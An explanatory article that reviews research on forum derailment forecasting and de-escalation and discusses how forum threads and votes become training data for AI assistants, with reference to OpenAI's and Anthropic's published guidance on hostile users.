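# What forum moderation research teaches about training data for assistant conduct

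## What do moderation researchers study, and how does forum text reach an AI assistant?

An internet forum is a website where people post public messages and reply to one another in threads. Moderation is the work of enforcing rules in those threads. Researchers in computing and the social sciences have studied it closely since the 2010s, helped by forums' written records of who replied to whom, when, and sometimes what a moderator did about it. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude learned to write partly from such records. Their developers want them to stay calm and useful when a user turns hostile, so it matters how people in those threads responded to hostility.

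In an invented example, a member of a home server forum asks why a backup script keeps emptying the folder it should be copying. Another member correctly replies that the source and destination paths are the wrong way round, and adds that page one of the manual explains this. The asker, who has just lost a year of photographs, responds, "Did you even read my post, you idiot?"

A moderator could now remove the comment, post a reminder of the forum's rule against insults, close the thread to new replies or ban the asker. Most Reddit moderators are unpaid volunteers who write and enforce the rules of a single community (a "subreddit") in addition to the company's sitewide rules. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, members elect their moderators, and experienced members do some of the moderation. Any other member of the home-server forum could repeat the fix without the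 jab about the manual, ask whether the photographs are still in the server's trash folder, tell the asker off, or join in. Readers who write nothing can still vote comments up or down, and on Reddit and Stack Exchange those votes help decide which replies appear first.

An AI assistant is usually in the position of the member who answered. Suppose the asker had taken the script to a chatbot, got the same correct answer and sent back the same insult. The assistant could not remove the message, and nobody else would be there to step in. It would be the target of the insult and also the only one around who could help with the photographs. If forum text is to serve as a model of conduct for assistants, the most important lines are therefore those that insulted helpers wrote next.

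The thread derails at the insult. Derailment is the point at which a discussion that began civilly turns into personal attacks. If the asker had grumbled about the manual and then tried the fix, the thread would have been a recovery, which is a tense discussion that calms down without reaching a personal attack. De-escalation is conduct that lowers hostility in an exchange while preserving its purpose. Closing the thread would stop the hostility at once, but it wouldn't count as de-escalation because the asker would still have a folder that empties itself.

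A moderator intervention is anything a moderator does to change a discussion or a user's behaviour, from posting a reminder to banning someone. One example is removal, in which a moderator or the platform takes down a comment. Removal differs from deletion, in which the commenter takes it down, perhaps after regretting an insult. A community norm is a standard of conduct that a community enforces or rewards, whether or not it is written down. The home-server forum may well have a written rule against insults and an unwritten one that lets veterans be curt with people who haven't read the manual.

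Moderation researchers often study whether the earlier comments in a thread predict that it will turn hostile, which replies calm people down, whether an intervention changes a person's later behavior, and how much the answers depend on the community. They usually use comment archives from Reddit or from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles, along with moderation logs, interviews and the occasional field experiment. Nearly all of this research concerns people talking in front of others. A private chat between one person and a program has no audience, so some findings may not apply there.

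### How a thread becomes training data

Forum text can shape a model through pretraining, through fine-tuning and through preference pairs.

Pretraining is the first training stage, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, roughly a word, in a very large collection. Developers obtain forum pages for this collection by scraping, which means copying them automatically from the open web, or under licence. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. The penalty is about 1.6 at a probability of 0.2 and about 0.5 at 0.6. The formula is the same whether the next word is part of the correct file path or is "idiot", so the model learns fixes, jabs and insults, and which tends to follow which. Pretraining gives the model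 a range of responses it can write more than a tendency to write any one of them, and later training influences which ones the assistant uses.

Votes can affect which text is used even at this stage. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, OpenAI collected web pages linked in Reddit posts with a net score of at least three. Reddit users' votes therefore served as a quality filter for pages that mostly had nothing to do with Reddit.

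Fine-tuning is later training, often with the same arithmetic, on a smaller set of examples chosen to shape behaviour. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples, three quarters of them from community sites such as Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. From Stack Exchange they took highly rated answers and discarded some types, including those written in the first person and those that referred to other answers. These filters are sensible if the aim is a clean, self-contained answer, but they would also remove nearly everything of interest in the home-server thread, because people under provocation write as "I" to "you" and refer to what the other person just said.

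A preference pair consists of two replies to the same prompt, with the better one marked. Developers use such pairs to train a model towards the better reply. In one common method, they first train a separate model to score replies by minimising the loss ln(1 + e^(*b* − *g*)), where *g* is the score of the better reply and *b* the score of the worse one. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the better reply leads by two points, and 2.13 when the worse reply leads by two. Developers then train the assistant to write replies that score well. The pair doesn't record why one reply was marked as better. If forum members gave forty votes to the reply with the jab and six to a gentler one, the scoring model learns to favour something about the first reply, which could be its correctness, its brevity or the jab.

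Anthropic used forum votes like this early on. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues first trained scoring models on large numbers of comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using votes to rank the Stack Exchange and Reddit text. They then trained the models on smaller sets of human judgements, and found that the first stage let the models learn more from fewer of these judgements. This work is now old and a poor guide to current practice.

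Current practice is much harder to establish. Reddit has licensed its data to Google and OpenAI, and in 2025 it sued Anthropic over scraping, so forum text has commercial value. But in their 2025 system cards (the technical reports that accompany new models), OpenAI and Anthropic describe their training data only by broad category, such as public web text, data from third parties and material from users or contractors. They don't disclose what share comes from forums, whether their copies include comments that moderators later removed, or whether any votes became preference pairs. Open projects disclose more. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data, lists Reddit among the sources of its Dolma collection.

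In January 2026, Anthropic published a new "constitution" for Claude, a long description of the values and behaviour it wants from the model (Fortune, 2026). In the accompanying post, Anthropic explains that Claude uses this document to produce training data: conversations where the constitution might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. Those rankings can serve the same purpose as Reddit votes did in 2021. The post doesn't give proportions or mention whether forum votes are still used. Forum text probably now reaches assistants mainly through pretraining, but its role in later training stages at the big companies is unknown.

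### What developers ask of an assistant under attack

OpenAI sets out its intentions in a public document called the Model Spec. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that it publishes the document partly because people need to be able to identify and question how AI treats them. The document is therefore a fair standard for judging training data too, though what applies to hostile users is mostly general guidance about manners.

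In the version of October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) asks for a professional tone by default, polite enough that a user could show the reply to a coworker. The assistant should sound like a colleague, not a close friend. Users can shift this default through their own tone. In OpenAI's example, a user opens with a long "yooo" and gets a cheerful "Yo!" back. Two other rules count against reading this as permission to answer insults with insults. Profanity belongs only in clearly appropriate contexts, and the assistant should not volunteer personal comments about the user. The assistant should also be friendly in a frank way, without sugar-coating things, turning saccharine or lapsing into therapy speak.

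One worked example in the Spec involves a user who is irritated with their parents for grounding them over being fifteen minutes late. OpenAI approves of a reply that acknowledges how harsh this feels and asks what might make the time indoors more bearable. It rejects a small lecture about consequences and a reply that takes the user's side and suggests sneaking out of the window. Extrapolating from this example, an assistant should probably respond similarly to anger at itself, acknowledging the frustration without preaching or giving in.

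OpenAI also leans against having the assistant end conversations. The assistant should not try to wrap up a conversation the user has not finished, and in discussions of mental health it "should never change or quit the conversation". Furious users are sometimes distressed, and a single line of text may not be enough to tell. OpenAI revised the Spec again on August 18, 2026. The changes described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises, guidance for older models and a new section on capabilities and limits, along with some small edits. The notes do not list abuse of the assistant as a topic.

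Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave. In its summary, Anthropic asks for frank help that treats users as intelligent adults. It also expresses concern for Claude's "psychological security", partly because this may affect the model's judgement. The summary has no rule about insults. Anthropic has put more specific wording in the system prompts, the instructions it places before every conversation in its apps, and has changed that wording several times.

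In one 2025 prompt, Anthropic told Claude to respond normally both to people who were unhappy with its work and to people who were rude to it. By November 2025 the company had written a separate instruction for rudeness. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded the new wording, under which Claude need not apologise to someone who is unnecessarily insulting and "can insist on kindness and dignity". For the later model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic told Claude to stay polite towards an abusive person and allowed it to end the conversation with a dedicated tool after one warning. Willison noticed that in the prompt for Fable 5.1, dated September 1, 2026 in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the company no longer encourages Claude to end the chat. Anthropic instead asks for "accountability without self-abasement, excessive apology, self-critique, or surrender".

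The word "surrender" matters because the answer in the home-server case was right. If an assistant responds to "you idiot" by saying it got the paths wrong, the user may calm down, but the script will go on destroying files. A system prompt takes effect when someone uses the model, after training is over. A natural guess is that a company that writes an instruction against excessive apology has seen its model apologise too much, which would mean that training alone had not produced the conduct it wanted.

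Together, the two companies' documents yield five target behaviours. "Stated" means the company has written the item down, and "inferred" means it follows from a more general rule.

| Target behaviour | OpenAI, Model Spec of October 2025 | Anthropic, constitution summary and system prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep working on the legitimate task | Inferred from the rule against wrapping up early | Stated in 2025 (respond normally to rudeness); inferred for Fable 5.1 from "surrender" |
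| Do not retaliate | Inferred from the courteous default and the rule on personal comments | Stated for Fable 5 (stay polite under abuse) |
| Set a boundary | Inferred, weakly, from the comparison with a colleague | Stated in November 2025 (may insist on kindness) |
| Do not grovel | Inferred from the rule against over-softened replies | Stated for Fable 5.1 |
| Do not flatter | Stated as a general rule, with no mention of hostility | Inferred from the call for frankness |

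The boundary has the least support because it rests almost wholly on one company's wording, which permits a boundary but doesn't require one. Withdrawal, in which an assistant steps back from a task, is missing because the developers have not settled on it. It can be soft (a pause) or hard (with no offer to resume). Anthropic allowed hard withdrawal after a warning and then stopped encouraging it, while OpenAI's general rules point towards staying.

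A reply to the owner of the lost photographs could do all five: "Stop the script before it runs again, then swap the two paths and try it on a test folder. After that I can help you look for the missing photographs, but please leave out the name-calling." A reply that gave the same help but ignored the insult would do four, and it may well be better after a single outburst from someone who has just lost a year of pictures.

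## How do civil discussions turn hostile, and can the turn be seen coming?

In the home-server thread, the crack about page one of the manual came before the insult, and a moderator might have seen it as a warning sign. Many forum regulars believe they can tell when a fight is coming. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the opening of a conversation contains such signs. It compared Wikipedia talk-page conversations that ended in a personal attack with others that stayed civil, using only the first comment and the first reply, before anyone had been rude.

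Suitable conversations are hard to find. By an earlier estimate, only about 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial, and the researchers had some 50 million conversations to search. They used a toxicity classifier to pick candidates in which every comment scored low until one scored high. Crowdworkers then read the candidates, and the researchers kept the 14% in which all three readers called the last comment a personal attack on someone present. In a second round, readers removed conversations that had been rude before the attack. The attacker also had to be one of the two people who opened the conversation, which excluded passing vandals. The researchers then paired each derailed conversation with a civil one from the same talk page, as close in time as possible, so that a model couldn't score well just by learning that pages about politics attract fights. They ended up with 1,270 conversations,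 half of them derailed.

One example is a pair of conversations from the talk page on the Dyatlov Pass incident, the deaths of nine Soviet hikers in 1959. In the conversation that derailed, an editor asked why the article left out a theory, and another replied with a pointed question about whether to add a bad source just because it exists. In the civil one, an editor wondered whether a newspaper was reliable, hedging with "it seems" and "I don't think", and another answered.

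The researchers compared cues across all the pairs using the log-odds ratio, ln[(*p*/(1 − *p*)) / (*q*/(1 − *q*))], where *p* is the share of derailed conversations whose opening contains the cue and *q* is the share of civil ones. The ratio is zero when the cue is equally common in both and positive when it is more common before an attack. It was positive for direct questions and sentences beginning with "you", and negative for greetings, thanks, hedges and offers to coordinate work. The results for thanks and for one measure of hedging were not statistically significant after a correction for testing many cues at once. The pattern in replies was similar, with "you" more common before an attack and sentences starting with "I" or "we" more common in conversations that stayed civil.

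Some of these cues came from the person who was later attacked. When the future attacker had started the conversation, the person they later attacked also tended to use "you" more than repliers in civil threads did. An assistant is usually in the replier's position, but this finding is a correlation and doesn't show that using "you" less would keep a conversation civil. Someone who already senses contempt in a question may answer more sharply, in which case the hostility caused the sharp answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the cause would take randomised experiments.

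The cues also don't predict very much. The task was to read the openings of two conversations and pick the one that ended in an attack, so random guessing would get 50%. A simple statistical model using 50 cues got 61.6%, or 64.9% with the toxicity classifier's scores added. Human volunteers got 72% on a sample of 100 pairs, by majority vote among three people. Knowing how experienced the editors were didn't help. The cues did somewhat better, at 67.4%, on pairs where the attack came only after the fourth comment, so they detect more than quarrels that have already started. Some of the conversations that both the volunteers and the model misjudged looked bad at the start but stayed civil because someone stayed calm or made amends.

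### Forecasting one comment at a time

A moderator has to judge each conversation on its own, rather than choose between two, without knowing how long it will run. In *Trouble on the Horizon*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) therefore built a model that forecasts derailment, re-estimating its probability after each comment.

After every comment, the model reads the conversation so far and estimates the probability of an attack. If the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold, the model raises an alert, and only the first alert counts for scoring. If the threshold is 0.6 and the estimates run 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, the alert comes after the third comment. If someone then launches an attack in the sixth, the alert was correct and its horizon, the distance from alert to attack, is three comments. If the conversation ends without an attack, the alert was a false positive, even if the estimate dropped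 to 0.1 straight afterwards. The false positive rate is the share of civil conversations that set off an alert at any point, and longer conversations have more opportunities to do so.

Their model, CRAFT, first learned to predict replies from a million unlabelled Wikipedia conversations. It then learned to forecast hostile turns from an expanded version of the 2018 set, with 4,188 conversations. CRAFT got 66.5% of the Wikipedia conversations right, but did no better than chance without the first stage of training. Its correct alerts came three comments before the hostile turn on average, and over half came at least three hours before it, which gives a volunteer some time to step in.

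Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, ran 13 models under identical conditions. Their main test was a set of 19,578 conversations from ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Half of the conversations derail. These are five of the models:

| Model | Accuracy | Derailing conversations caught | False positive rate | Horizon (comments) | Recovery score |
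|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 | +4.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.6% | 73.4% | 36.1% | 4.2 | +1.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7% | 76.0% | 34.6% | 4.0 | +2.9 |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% | 3.9 | +1.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.5% | 78.4% | 37.5% | 4.1 | +2.0 |

The best models wrongly flag about a third of conversations that stay civil. Attacks are rare on real forums, so most alerts would be false. If 20 in 1,000 conversations derailed, a moderator would get about 350 alerts at Gemma2's rates, and 15 of them would be correct. A stricter threshold would produce fewer alerts but miss more attacks. The largest of these models has 14 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so current systems may do better.

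The last column is new in this study. Under the usual scoring, a model gets no credit for lowering its estimate when a tense thread calms down. Tran and colleagues therefore define

Recovery = (*CR* − *IR*) / *N*

where *N* is the number of test conversations. *CR* counts the civil ones in which the model raised an alert but was back under the threshold at its last estimate. *IR* counts the derailing ones in which it did the same, wrongly. For Gemma2 the figures are 8.4% and 6.6%, hence +1.8. A recovery in this sense belongs to the forecast and not necessarily to the people. They may have calmed down, or the model may have overrated a harmless remark and corrected itself.

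Gemma2's false alarms make up about 17% of all test conversations (a third of the civil half), so roughly half of them had lapsed by the final estimate. The recovery score is the accuracy a model would have if only its last estimate counted, minus its official accuracy. Gemma2's accuracy would be 72.8% on that last estimate alone. No moderator can wait for it, though, since nobody knows in advance which comment is the last one before an attack. The score also needs careful interpretation, since CRAFT probably has the highest one in the table because it raises so many false alarms that more of them can lapse.

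When Tran and colleagues gave Gemma2 only the latest comment each time, without the conversation around it, accuracy fell slightly, from 71.0% to 68.7%, but the recovery score dropped from +1.8 to −4.7. So most of Gemma2's above-chance accuracy comes from how heated individual comments look, and context mainly helps it determine when to withdraw an alert.

This fits an experiment by Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*. Using the Wikipedia set, they trained one small model to detect whether a conversation contained an attack and another of the same kind to forecast the attack from the civil part alone. The first scored 95.5% and the second 65.4%. They also gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a few worked examples and asked it to forecast. It predicted derailment for 73.6% of conversations when only half derailed,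 so a general-purpose chat model, at least of that generation, overpredicted derailment.

Part of the problem is how researchers train forecasters. Each conversation has a single label, derailed or civil, and researchers usually show it to the model once, as it stood just before the final comment. If a thread nearly turns hostile at the fourth comment but has settled down by the ninth, the model sees only the settled version, labeled "civil", and never has to make a forecast at the fourth comment. Tran and colleagues suspect that this is why models overestimate the risk of derailment at such moments. In support, they found that the best alert threshold was above 0.5 in 28 of 30 training runs, with a mean of 0.65.

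The obvious remedy is to train on partial threads as well, but a thread's final label often describes its early comments poorly. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021) tried this remedy in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*. On high-quality data, the model gave earlier warnings and performed slightly worse overall, but its performance dropped much further on noisy data.

### Waiting for the next reply

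People seem to handle the tense moments differently. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) turned forecasting into a game for nine student volunteers. Players saw a ChangeMyView conversation one comment at a time and, after each comment, either revealed the next or declared that the conversation was going awry. They tried to read civil conversations to the end and stop the others before the attack appeared. After a warm-up, each player played two rounds of ten conversations, drawn from a pool of 84.

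In the second round, the players' false positive rate was 15.6%, against 36.2% for Gemma2 on the same conversations. But the players missed more attacks than the model, catching 55.6% of them, so overall accuracy was about the same. Nine players each judged five civil conversations, so 15.6% is only seven false alarms in 45 judgements. If the judgements were independent, the players' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%, which is still below the model's.

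Kim and colleagues correctly call this the first human baseline for the task, even though people had made guesses for the 2018 study. Those volunteers chose once between two openings. The players in 2026 saw one conversation at a time and had to decide after every comment whether to act, so their results aren't comparable to the earlier 72%.

Kim and colleagues conclude that people hold back alerts selectively, when they expect a tense moment to pass. They used the model's probability as a measure of tension and found that players raised alerts at a lower average level than the model did (0.61 against 0.72), so the players were not simply harder to alarm. Tension fell by the next comment after 61% of the model's alerts, but after only 24% of the players' alerts.

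I̶t is a plausible reading, but the comparison favours the humans.

The model raises an alert exactly when its estimate has jumped, and a noisy number that has just jumped tends to come down again whatever the people in the thread do. Human alerts don't depend on that number, so this effect doesn't apply to them. A fairer test is to compare only the model's false alarms. Tension fell after 71.6% of these overall, and after 78.6% of those where a human player had chosen to wait. The difference is in the same direction but much smaller.

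Kim and colleagues then enabled the system to delay an alert. When the estimate crosses the threshold, a second model, trained on ChangeMyView conversations, writes ten possible next replies. The forecaster scores the conversation again with each reply attached separately. If at least eight of the ten bring the estimate back to the threshold or below, the system waits for the real next comment. Otherwise it raises the alert.

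In one thread about whether people should criticise Leonardo DiCaprio's dating life, a participant asked, in effect, whether the other side wanted to forbid the word "creepy". The estimated risk of the thread turning hostile rose to 0.65, enough for an alert, but the system waited because nine of the ten simulated replies were calm. The real reply brought the estimate down to 0.50, the questioner later explained that the question was sincere, and nobody attacked anyone. The method failed on a thread about the Christian God, where the estimate again reached 0.65 and nine simulated replies were calm. The real reply was a reworded argument ending in a sarcastic "There, that better?" The forecaster scored this as a drop in tension, but two comments later a moderator had to remove something.

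Across the whole test set, waiting cut the false positive rate from 34.3% to 26.7% and left accuracy unchanged at 70.9%, but the share of attacks caught fell from 76.1% to 68.4%. Much of this change could be achieved by raising the threshold, which also reduces false alarms and misses more attacks. When the researchers set the old system's threshold to give the same false positive rate, it caught 66.8% of attacks, so the simulations add a point or two beyond what a higher threshold would achieve. Waiting at random did worse, with 69.4% accuracy and a false positive rate of 30.2%.

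Simulation can't forecast attacks if the generator is always polite. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan had earlier used generated continuations to forecast attacks, in an easier version of the task where the model is told that the next comment is the last. They reached 71.4% on the Wikipedia set, but only after fine-tuning their generator on forum conversations, because language models with the usual safety training rarely wrote offensive replies.

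### What the labels teach

A model trained to forecast derailment on ChangeMyView learns to predict moderators' decisions, because a conversation counts as derailed if a moderator removed a comment under the subreddit's Rule 2, which forbids rudeness and hostility to other users. A thread containing an insult that no moderator noticed is labeled civil, and threads with either label may contain rude comments early on. Tran and colleagues also dropped every conversation containing a comment that its author had deleted. They had a good reason, since the surviving text no longer matched what participants had seen, but the rule would also exclude threads in which someone reconsidered an insult and deleted it.

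The Wikipedia labels are cleaner but less useful for studying de-escalation. Crowdworkers screened out conversations with rude comments before the final one, so the set can contain few that grew nasty and then recovered. Consistent with this, Gemma2 correctly dropped an alert in 4.1% of the Wikipedia conversations, about half the ChangeMyView figure. Kim and colleagues' waiting rule also helped less on Wikipedia and slightly reduced accuracy there.

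Neither dataset labels recoveries. The "civil" label covers both a thread in which two people politely agreed about a comma and one in which they nearly turned hostile but then made up. Anyone who wants recoveries would have to find them another way, perhaps by looking for threads where the model's estimate of hostility rose and then fell, and reading them to see whether the people had calmed down or the model had been wrong.

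A bigger gap for assistants is that derailed conversations in both sets stop at the attack, so the data leaves out what the insulted person wrote next. In the home-server case, the data would end with "you idiot". Stopping there makes sense for forecasting, where everything after the attack is irrelevant. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil acknowledge that a conversation can recover after an attack or include another, and that a single label per conversation doesn't capture this.

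Results also depend on which civil discussions are used for comparison. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan also used a different ChangeMyView collection, in which the fourth comment either contained a personal attack or had persuaded the original poster. The small model that scored 65.4% on Wikipedia scored 84.2% here from the first three comments, probably because discussions that change someone's mind look very different from those that lead to an attack. Moderators and assistants face something closer to a harder task, which is telling an ordinary stubborn disagreement from one that will end in an attack.

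### Bug reports and other communities

People on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults in it, mostly want something fixed, so they are more like the owner of the broken backup script than Wikipedia editors and ChangeMyView debaters, who are there to argue. For *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) assembled 159 GitHub threads that derailed and 207 that did not. Most of the derailed threads came from discussions that project maintainers had locked as too heated, off-topic or spam.

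In each derailed thread, the researchers marked the first toxic comment and the earlier comments where the discussion had begun to sour. The median gap between the first sour comment and the first toxic one was three comments. In 64% of threads the toxic comment followed within 24 hours, but in a quarter it took more than a week. Bitter frustration was the most common tone in the sour comments (43%), followed by impatience (23%). Insults made up only 6% of them, compared with 25% of the toxic comments. Second-person pronouns such as "you" appeared in 61% of sour comments and about 44% of ordinary ones, a pattern similar to the one on Wikipedia.

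The most common trigger, at 23%, was a tool that failed or an error message nobody could get rid of. Technical disagreement came next at 20%, then misunderstandings at 17%. In one misunderstanding, a user took offence at the suggestion that they hadn't searched for earlier reports of the problem.

Of 198 toxic threads, 34 turned toxic with no earlier sign that the annotators could find. Imran and colleagues left these out, which inflates their forecasting results. They had a language model summarise how the participants were treating one another, ignoring the technical content, and then estimate the risk from the summary. The best version reached an F1 score of 0.90. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alerts that were right and the share of attacks that were caught.) The test also gave the model everything up to the last comment before the toxic one, and the score is the best of four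 thresholds tried on the same threads. The best score on an older, independent GitHub collection was 0.80. The researchers add that the language models' pretraining data may have included some of these public threads.

In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026) tested whether a forecaster trained in one community works in another. They tested all six directions between Wikipedia, ChangeMyView and an enlarged GitHub set. The table gives the best result from any of their models, averaged over different amounts of training data. Results are in macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for derailing and for civil conversations. Random guessing gets 50.

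| Trained on | Tested on Wikipedia | Tested on ChangeMyView | Tested on GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 62.5 | 51.2 | 65.5 |
| ChangeMyView | 61.5 | 65.3 | 64.2 |
| GitHub | 56.7 | 36.2 | 71.6 |

A forecaster trained on ChangeMyView does almost as well on Wikipedia as one trained there, but a forecaster trained on Wikipedia scores close to chance on ChangeMyView. Transfer to GitHub works best when the model also learns to recognise speech acts, which are the things people do with a comment, such as complaining, criticising or suggesting. A standard model trained on Wikipedia text alone scored 59.1 on GitHub, while the version that relied most heavily on speech acts scored 65.5. Speech acts may help because a complaint about a footnote and a complaint about a software update are the same kind of act, even though they share few words.

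The worst result came from training on GitHub and testing on ChangeMyView, where the score of 36.2 was well below random guessing. A model that gives every conversation the same verdict scores 33.3 on a balanced test, so 36.2 suggests something close to that. The best model could still rank conversations by risk to some extent, scoring 57.6 on a measure that needs no threshold, where chance is 50. But the threshold had stopped working. People go to ChangeMyView to argue, and a threshold learned from bug reports may well have treated ordinary debate there as trouble, though the scores alone don't show which verdict the model kept giving.

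## Which replies calm a hostile exchange, and how common are they?

The derailment datasets stop at the attack, so they don't show what people write after an insult. Most of the relevant research covers abuse and hate speech on Twitter and Reddit, where the target is often a whole group and the person who replies is often a passing stranger. Those settings are quite different from the home-server forum, but researchers have counted the replies there and run experiments with them.

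### How often anyone tries

In *The Power of Social Norms*, Aleksandric, Singhal and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled Twitter conversations from 2021 and 2023 and kept 9,107 in which someone had posted a toxic reply. They counted a reply as toxic if Perspective, Google's automatic toxicity classifier, scored it at least 0.7. In 57% of these conversations, nobody directly answered the toxic tweet within the 48 hours that the researchers recorded.

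The classifier also flags people swearing about films, so two annotators read 200 of the conversations that had replies. In 61 of them, the toxic tweet attacked a person or a group. The annotators searched the 1,440 replies in those 61 conversations for "positive standing up", which covered respectfully correcting a misunderstanding, setting a boundary, disagreeing civilly and defending the target. They found 20 such replies (1.4%), in 12 of the conversations.

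Of the 61 attacks that got an answer, 12 (about 20%) drew a calm reply, though with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 31%. If the ignored toxic tweets contained attacks at a similar rate, roughly 9% of all conversations with an attack got a calm reply. The annotators didn't separate targets from bystanders, so calm replies from the person under attack, whose position an assistant would be in, may be rarer still. But the annotators might not have counted replies that ignored the insult and continued with the subject, which is often the right way for an assistant to reply.

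Pushing back against hostility didn't always calm the exchange, either. In one Twitter thread about a Texas politician, a user called him an idiot and a pig. Someone answered that vaccines and masks were personal choices that others should respect, and the next person to reply asked whether that commenter was stupid.

Silence is common on Reddit too. In *Measuring and Forecasting Conversation Incivility* (Yu, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), about 47% of 38,041 replies to hateful posts got no response. The replies came from an existing collection that covers 39 subreddits. Some people stay away on purpose. *Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) reports a survey of 47 ChangeMyView members, 62% of whom said they were less likely to join a discussion they expected to turn uncivil. Crowds may also discourage people from stepping in, since in the Twitter data each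 additional participant before the toxic tweet was associated with about 2% fewer people answering civilly after it.

### What counts as a good outcome

To compare replies, researchers need a measure of how the rest of the thread went. Yu and colleagues score everything that comes after a reply *r* as

*S*(*r*) = 0.75 *A*(*r*) − 0.15 *P*(*r*) − 0.10 *N*(*r*)

where *A* stands for antisocial comments (offensive, hateful or abusive), *P* for positive ones and *N* for neutral ones, all according to automatic classifiers. The formula dampens each person's count, for instance by taking its square root, so that ten insults from ten people weigh as much as a hundred from one person. If one person posts four insults, which all the antisocial classifiers catch, and two others post a friendly comment and a neutral one, the score is 0.75 × 2 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 1.25.

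The researchers chose the weights that best matched human judgements of which of two conversations was more uncivil. Agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.67 with antisocial comments alone, so including friendliness barely improved it.

The paper labels roughly the top quarter of scores "high incivility" and the bottom quarter "low". The cut-off for "low" is −0.10, which is the score of a thread containing only one neutral comment. A low score can therefore mean that two people made up, or just that someone posted a single neutral comment such as "ok".

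*Conversations Gone Alright* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies what makes a conversation good, beyond the absence of abuse. The researchers took eight categories of prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour that benefits others, from social psychology and found ways to measure each on Reddit. Annotators read 2,388 pairs of conversations and picked the more prosocial one in each. The table gives the correlation between the annotators' choices and some of the measures, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

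| Category | Measure | Correlation with human choice |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Links to educational sites | 0.62 |
| Gratitude | Expressions of thanks | 0.32 |
| Esteem enhancement | Compliments | 0.54 |
| Esteem enhancement | Average politeness | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Social support | Average supportiveness | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Social cohesion | Longest exchange between two people | 0.62 |
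| Fundraising and donating | Links to charities | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Mentoring | Replies that give advice | 0.40 |
| Absence of antisocial behaviour | Share of non-toxic replies | 0.34 |

Politeness did surprisingly badly. Part of the explanation may be that most of the successful measures are counts, which tend to rise with the length of a conversation. The number of replies alone scored 0.60. Politeness and supportiveness are averages, so length can't inflate them. Even so, the results suggest that people judge a conversation more by whether it kept going and produced something useful than by its manners. A home-server thread in which the helper and the angry asker recovered the photographs together would probably do well on this test, even if neither was polite.

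Early comments only weakly predict which conversations will turn out this way. Bao and colleagues combined the measures into one score and tried to predict it from the original post and the first comment. Their models explained about 26% of the variation. In picking which of two first comments would lead to the more prosocial conversation, the best model was right 57.8% of the time and people 56.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. The test set had about 340 pairs, so the model beat people by only about five pairs. ChangeMyView was among the ten subreddits with the largest prediction errors.

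### Why a calm thread after a calm reply proves little

Calm replies tend to come before calmer threads. Aleksandric and colleagues compared the toxicity of the first reply with the share of toxic tweets in the rest of the thread, using the 2,230 conversations with at least two tweets after the toxic one. A first reply at the top of the toxicity scale was associated with a share about 5 percentage points higher than a first reply at the bottom. The link is statistically solid but weak, since the whole model, including its controls for topic and account type, explained only 2.3% of the variation. Salehabadi, Groggel and colleagues (2021) reported a similar pattern in tweets from April 2020 in *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets*, although the two teams share members.

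On Reddit, the replies that came before high incivility were longer and contained more hostile words, more negations and more uses of "I" and "you". They also contained more question marks. This seems to conflict with the common advice to ask an angry person questions, but many of those questions may have been insincere. When Yu and colleagues examined 100 mistakes by their best forecasting model, 26 involved rhetorical questions, such as "Maybe go look in a mirror?" Another 13 were replies full of swearing that the model wrongly predicted would cause trouble.

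The researchers warn against treating these findings as cause and effect, and their data support the warning. The hateful posts that began the worst threads were already more negative than the others. A nasty post may provoke both a harsh reply and the hostility that follows, so the reply may not have caused that hostility.

Suppose 200 helpers on the home-server forum get insulted, 100 by people who have just lost their files and snapped, and 100 by people who came for a fight. The helpers answer 60 of the first group calmly, but only 20 of the second. Suppose the answer makes no difference, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second settle down regardless. Of the 80 threads with a calm answer, 52 settle down, or 65%. Of the other 120, 48 do, or 40%. Threads with a calm answer settle down at a rate 25 percentage points higher, even though the calm answers had no effect.

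A reply can also seem to have calmed a thread when it didn't. A strict community may produce both calm repliers and calm threads. And the person who wrote the first reply often writes several of the later ones, so a thread can score as calmer simply because a calm person kept posting in it.

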